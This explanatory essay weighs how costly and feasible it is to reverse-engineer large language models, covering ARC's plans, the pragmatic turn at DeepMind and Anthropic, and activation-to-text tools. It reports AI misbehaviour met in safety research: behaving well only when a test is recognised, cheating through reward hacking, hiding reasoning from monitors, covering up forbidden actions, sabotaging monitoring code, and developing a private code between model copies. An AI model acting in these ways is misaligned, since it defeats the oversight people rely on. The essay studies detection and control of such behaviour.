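The physical medium should not make larger networks harder to explain, because the weights determine the computation at any size. But many language models now work as agents that run programs and read web pages, so their behaviour also depends on things outside the weights. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind list tool use, long interactions and random sampling of tokens among the obstacles to reverse engineering. The evolved circuit was similarly affected by influences missing from its wiring diagram, but researchers can record everything a program or web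 page sends to a language model.

One could test these predictions by asking researchers to forecast a model's behaviour on new inputs from descriptions of its neurons alone. If the forecasts were as good for large models as for small ones, the number of parts would be the main problem. If they were worse for large models even though each description was still accurate, interactions between parts would be the more likely cause.

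### What it would cost to describe one model

Gemma 3 27B has about 1.33 million neurons. If an AI agent could write and test a description of one neuron for $1, describing every neuron would cost $1.33 million, or twice that if positive and negative activations need separate descriptions. The $1 price is an assumption that makes the arithmetic easy, and the real price could be much higher or lower. A person who took ten minutes per neuron and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 110 years.

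Describing how the neurons interact could require far more detail. For subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, researchers needed about 100 connections per neuron. The second row of the table applies this ratio to Gemma. The ratio comes from one behaviour in another model, so it is only a rough guide.

| What needs a description | Number | Cost at $1 each | Cost at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|---|
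| Every neuron | 1.33 million | $1.33 million | $13,300 |
| 100 connections per neuron | 133 million | $133 million | $1.33 million |
| Every pair of neurons | 880 billion | $880 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Every group of three neurons | 3.9 × 10¹⁷ | $3.9 × 10¹⁷ | $3.9 × 10¹⁵ |

If only a small share of pairs matter and researchers can find them cheaply, a large company could afford to check them. Checking every pair would cost too much even for a large company, and no plausible budget would cover checking every group of three.

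Checking pairs of neurons also becomes more work faster than describing neurons one by one. The largest Gemma 3 model takes 36 times as much work as the smallest to describe neuron by neuron, but about 1,300 times as much to check pair by pair. A thousandfold drop in the price of AI labour would easily make up for the extra neurons but not quite for the extra pairs.

The task also adds to the work of explaining a model. If the quantization model is right, explaining the first 1,000 pieces would cover almost half of a language model's predictions, and explaining the next 999,000 would add only 24 percentage points.

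### ARC's plan to master small networks first

ARC takes the problem of interactions most seriously. It argues that before researchers can fully understand models with billions of parameters, they probably have to make understanding a few hundred parameters easy. Working on tiny networks would either help them do that or show how far they are from it.

ARC does not expect people to reach that point by describing neurons. It regards its analysis of the *AlgZoo* networks as a warm-up for an algorithm that would produce mechanistic estimates automatically, whether or not anyone could understand the reasoning behind them. ARC therefore calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not "interpretability".

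ARC's method for networks with random weights, cumulant propagation, gives an idea of what such an algorithm might look like. It calculates how the activations are distributed at each layer. Suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 3 and 4, and its two inputs vary independently along the standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weighted sum then also follows a bell curve with an average of 0, and its standard deviation is

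√(3² + 4²) = 5

ReLU replaces the negative half of this curve with zeros, so the neuron's average activation is 5/√(2π), or about 2. The calculation is exact and needs no samples.

The task becomes harder in the next layer because the activations no longer follow a bell curve, and they depend on one another because the neurons share inputs. The algorithm must track more properties of the distribution or accept errors, which can build up from layer to layer. Very wide layers help because a sum of many small contributions again roughly follows a bell curve.

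Training makes the weights work together in ways that this method does not account for. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation, if it is given suitable "advice" about the network's structure. The advice could describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly be a random draw, which would be a compressed version of the weights. ARC is still working on this step, and without it the method has little practical use.

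*Returning to ARC* (2026), by the organisation's executive director, sets out two bets behind the plan. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, even if nobody knows it yet. For example, nobody can deduce from GPT-5.6's weights how many simple mathematics problems it will solve, although anyone can measure this by testing it. The director thinks an explanation exists, and that the only difference between GPT-5.6 and the systems mathematicians and physicists have explained is that GPT-5.6 is far more complex.

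The second bet is that explaining a system is not much harder than finding it. If this is right, larger models take more computation to explain, roughly in proportion to the computation used to train them. ARC's director puts the chance of this below 50%. The director also estimates a chance of about 10% that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

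Thompson's tone discriminator fits the second bet poorly, since evolving it took two to three weeks and an incomplete analysis took months. But people did that analysis by hand and could not measure everything on the chip. ARC hopes to search for explanations automatically in networks where every number is available, so the discriminator is weak evidence against the plan.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic choose nearer goals

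Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal in December 2025. Nanda and colleagues explained that they were disappointed by their own and others' progress. Sparse autoencoders still had large errors that didn't seem to be going away. Backup parts, like those in GPT-2 small, made ablations hard to interpret. Models designed to be interpretable showed no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the most capable ones.

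The team also wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that AI will match people at all kinds of tasks within two to five years. It now starts from a safety problem, picks a "proxy task" that researchers can measure on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first.

Its main example is a problem Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers took the model's activations on a prompt that indicated a test and subtracted its activations on a prompt that indicated a real user. They then subtracted this difference from the model's activations during the tests, and the rate rose to about 8%.

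The method needed only a single pair of prompts and no knowledge of how the model recognises a test. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. However, changing a model's activations can itself cause bad behaviour, and Nanda and colleagues describe ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains that the team still considers sparse autoencoders good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what to look for. When researchers already have a concept in mind, simpler methods detect and change it better. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said there was no realistic prospect of understanding enough of a model to give the "robust guarantees" some people want.

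Critics worry about what the field loses by working this way. One commenter on the team's announcement argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to how researchers measure success. Methods that use a model's internals have to compete with methods that don't and that need fewer resources, so researchers may keep pursuing whatever scores well on the task, even if it adds little understanding.

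The disagreement is partly about timing. A method that beats a simple alternative on today's models is useful now, but it may fail on later models for reasons nobody understands. ARC's approach could explain the failure, but it might be ready too late or not at all.

During 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team also shifted towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months, and towards describing models at levels other than their smallest parts. One reason Lindsey gives is that developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less informative for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that models have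 attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what led to this.

These reasons concern the urgency of safety work. They would apply even if complete explanations were possible in principle, so the two companies' change of strategy is only indirect evidence about how hard large models are to explain.

### Giving the work to AI agents

People who still hope to understand whole networks often expect AI agents to do most of the work. Cammarata wants researchers to study a network's own neurons and connections and "run experiments at agentic scale" to test their explanations. Nanda and colleagues report that agents can already do some kinds of investigation, and ARC is recruiting someone to automate as much of its research as possible.

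Describing neurons suits agents well because the job consists of many similar tasks and a program can score each description. A careless or dishonest description would usually get a low score, so people don't have to trust the agent that wrote it.

An agent's account of how thousands of neurons work together is harder to check, because it may be too long for a person to read and the number of possible tests is enormous. The mathematical results on finding network circuits apply to AI agents as much as to people. Agents can try more shortcuts, but if a network has none, more labour will not make up for exponential growth in the work required. ARC's director expects that AI research on open-ended conceptual questions may remain "slop" optimised to look good in the short term.

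If understanding a model required a more capable one, researchers would always depend on a system that nobody had explained. The pseudonymous tsogt (2026) argues in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretability* that weaker models can interpret stronger ones. The argument relies on the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different models come to represent the world in similar ways. If so, a small, well-tested model could describe much of what happens in a larger one, but not the concepts that only the larger model has. Those concepts may be the ones people most need explained.

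### Translating activations into text

Some methods translate a model's activations directly into words without analyzing its individual parts. They are attractive for large models because the amount of work depends on how many activations someone wants to read, and reading one takes little more work in a model with a million neurons than in one with a thousand.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, such as whether they represent the user as a child. Researchers train the oracle on questions whose answers they already know. They can test it by training a secret into a model and checking whether the oracle finds it. The oracle may be less reliable on questions unlike those in its training, and a leading question could produce a plausible but wrong answer.

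Natural language autoencoders need no list of questions and answers. Neuronpedia names this as the main difference from the earlier work by Karvonen, Pan and others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their two copies of the model the verbalizer, which writes the text, and the reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation a from it:

text = verbalizer(a)

â = reconstructor(text)

Training reduces the difference between a and its reconstruction, â. Words cannot change by tiny amounts as weights can, so the researchers use reinforcement learning, which makes the verbalizer more likely to produce passages that led to good reconstructions.

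This process doesn't directly reward passages for being readable or true. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which "the user is a gardener" meant that the model had recognised a test. The reconstruction would be excellent, but the passage would mislead readers. Both copies start with the ordinary meanings of words, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the passages in other ways. They tested whether the passages contained facts that one could infer from a conversation, such as the user's occupation, and found that the passages became more informative during training in all three Claude models they studied. They compared their audit findings on Claude Opus 4.6 with those from other interpretability methods, and changed the prompts to see whether the model responded as the passages suggested. They also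 gave the tool to AI agents asked to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

A particular passage can still be wrong. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that the verbalizer can describe thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace a statement in the passage to a part of the activation. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* favours a compromise between pragmatic and ambitious research. It accompanies a method called Predictive Concept Decoders, in which one network reduces the activations to a short list of concepts and another answers questions using only that list. People can then see which concepts an answer could have come from.

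The J-lens (Jacobian lens), which Shone and Dunlap used to study what neurons contribute, is much simpler because it doesn't use a second language model. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes per small change in each input. If raising one number by 0.1 raises another by 0.3, the corresponding entry is 3. The J-lens averages many such tables into one fixed table for each layer. Multiplying an activation by its layer's table shows which tokens the activation tends to promote.

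A few bad positions can give an average the wrong sign. If nine positions give an entry of 3 and a tenth gives −40, the average is −1.3. Ayonrinde and Lindsey addressed this with an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts the activations at each layer into groups and calculates a separate table for each group. They combined the tables using learned weights, which mostly discarded the groups that gave poor results, and filtered out tokens that appeared without good reason. They judged the result by whether it showed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. For example, when the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a good lens should show "Texas".

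It is easy to conclude too much from readable output. Anthropic's paper on the J-lens compares some of the patterns it reports to a well-known theory of conscious thought. Bergmann (2026) writes in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI* that many people took this as a claim that the models are conscious, although the paper only draws an analogy.

Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving easier than fully explaining the mechanisms, and that Anthropic already uses such translation tools in monitors for its deployed models. But the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

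### Which safety questions need a complete account

Many safety questions are about something a model has already done. In Nanda's example, a model puts a serious security flaw into code meant to monitor AI systems. People then need to know whether the model was confused or acted deliberately, because, Nanda argues, they won't respond properly without a strong case. A local explanation is enough here. Investigators have the exact input, can rerun it with small changes, and don't need to know what the model would do on other inputs.

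Local findings can also help with a whole class of behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI looked for the causes of misaligned answers after harmful further training. One method compares the model before and after this training and selects the features whose activations differ most.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to detect the signal while a model is working. A probe can be useful even if nobody knows how the model produces the signal. But its success on known kinds of cheating does not show that every kind produces the same signal.

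| Question | What an answer requires |
|---|---|
| Why did the model do this? | An explanation of one case, with tests on similar inputs |
| Did the model behave well only because it recognised a test? | A way to find and change one internal signal |
| Is the model cheating now? | A signal that reliably accompanies cheating |
| How often will the model cause a disaster? | An estimate that covers all the inputs it will receive |
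| Could any input make the model cause a disaster? | An account that covers every way this could happen |

The last two questions are much harder because they also concern inputs that nobody has tried. If a model did something harmful on three inputs in every million, a million random tests would have a 5% chance of missing the behaviour entirely. Over a billion uses, the model would still cause harm about 3,000 times. The tests are even less informative if the behaviour depends on a trigger, such as a particular date or password, that random inputs almost never contain. Explaining what the model does on the million tested inputs would not help, just as testing the box with switch 1 off reveals nothing about the table.

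ARC wants to estimate how often a behaviour will occur without waiting for it to happen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to build an estimator for how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The estimator has to be hard to fool, because this training would otherwise favour models that cause catastrophes in ways it misses. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's early work, ARC's Jacob Hilton reports that methods using a model's internals can estimate the probability of rare outputs more accurately than simple random sampling.

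Even a low estimate does not guarantee that the behaviour will never occur. A guarantee has to cover every input, which normally requires a complete account of everything that could lead to the behaviour. Nanda thinks that reverse engineering a model thoroughly enough to be sure it contains no deception is too narrow a goal for the field.

A guarantee does not always require understanding the whole system. Thompson and Layzell did not know how the tone discriminator stores the length of a pulse, but they could still argue that errors would not build up, because its logic returns to the same stable state every time the input goes high. To make a similar argument about a language model, researchers would have to find something that every harmful action depends on and show that the model cannot act harmfully without it. A probe that detects the harmful actions in a test set does not establish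 this, because the model may have another way to produce harmful actions.
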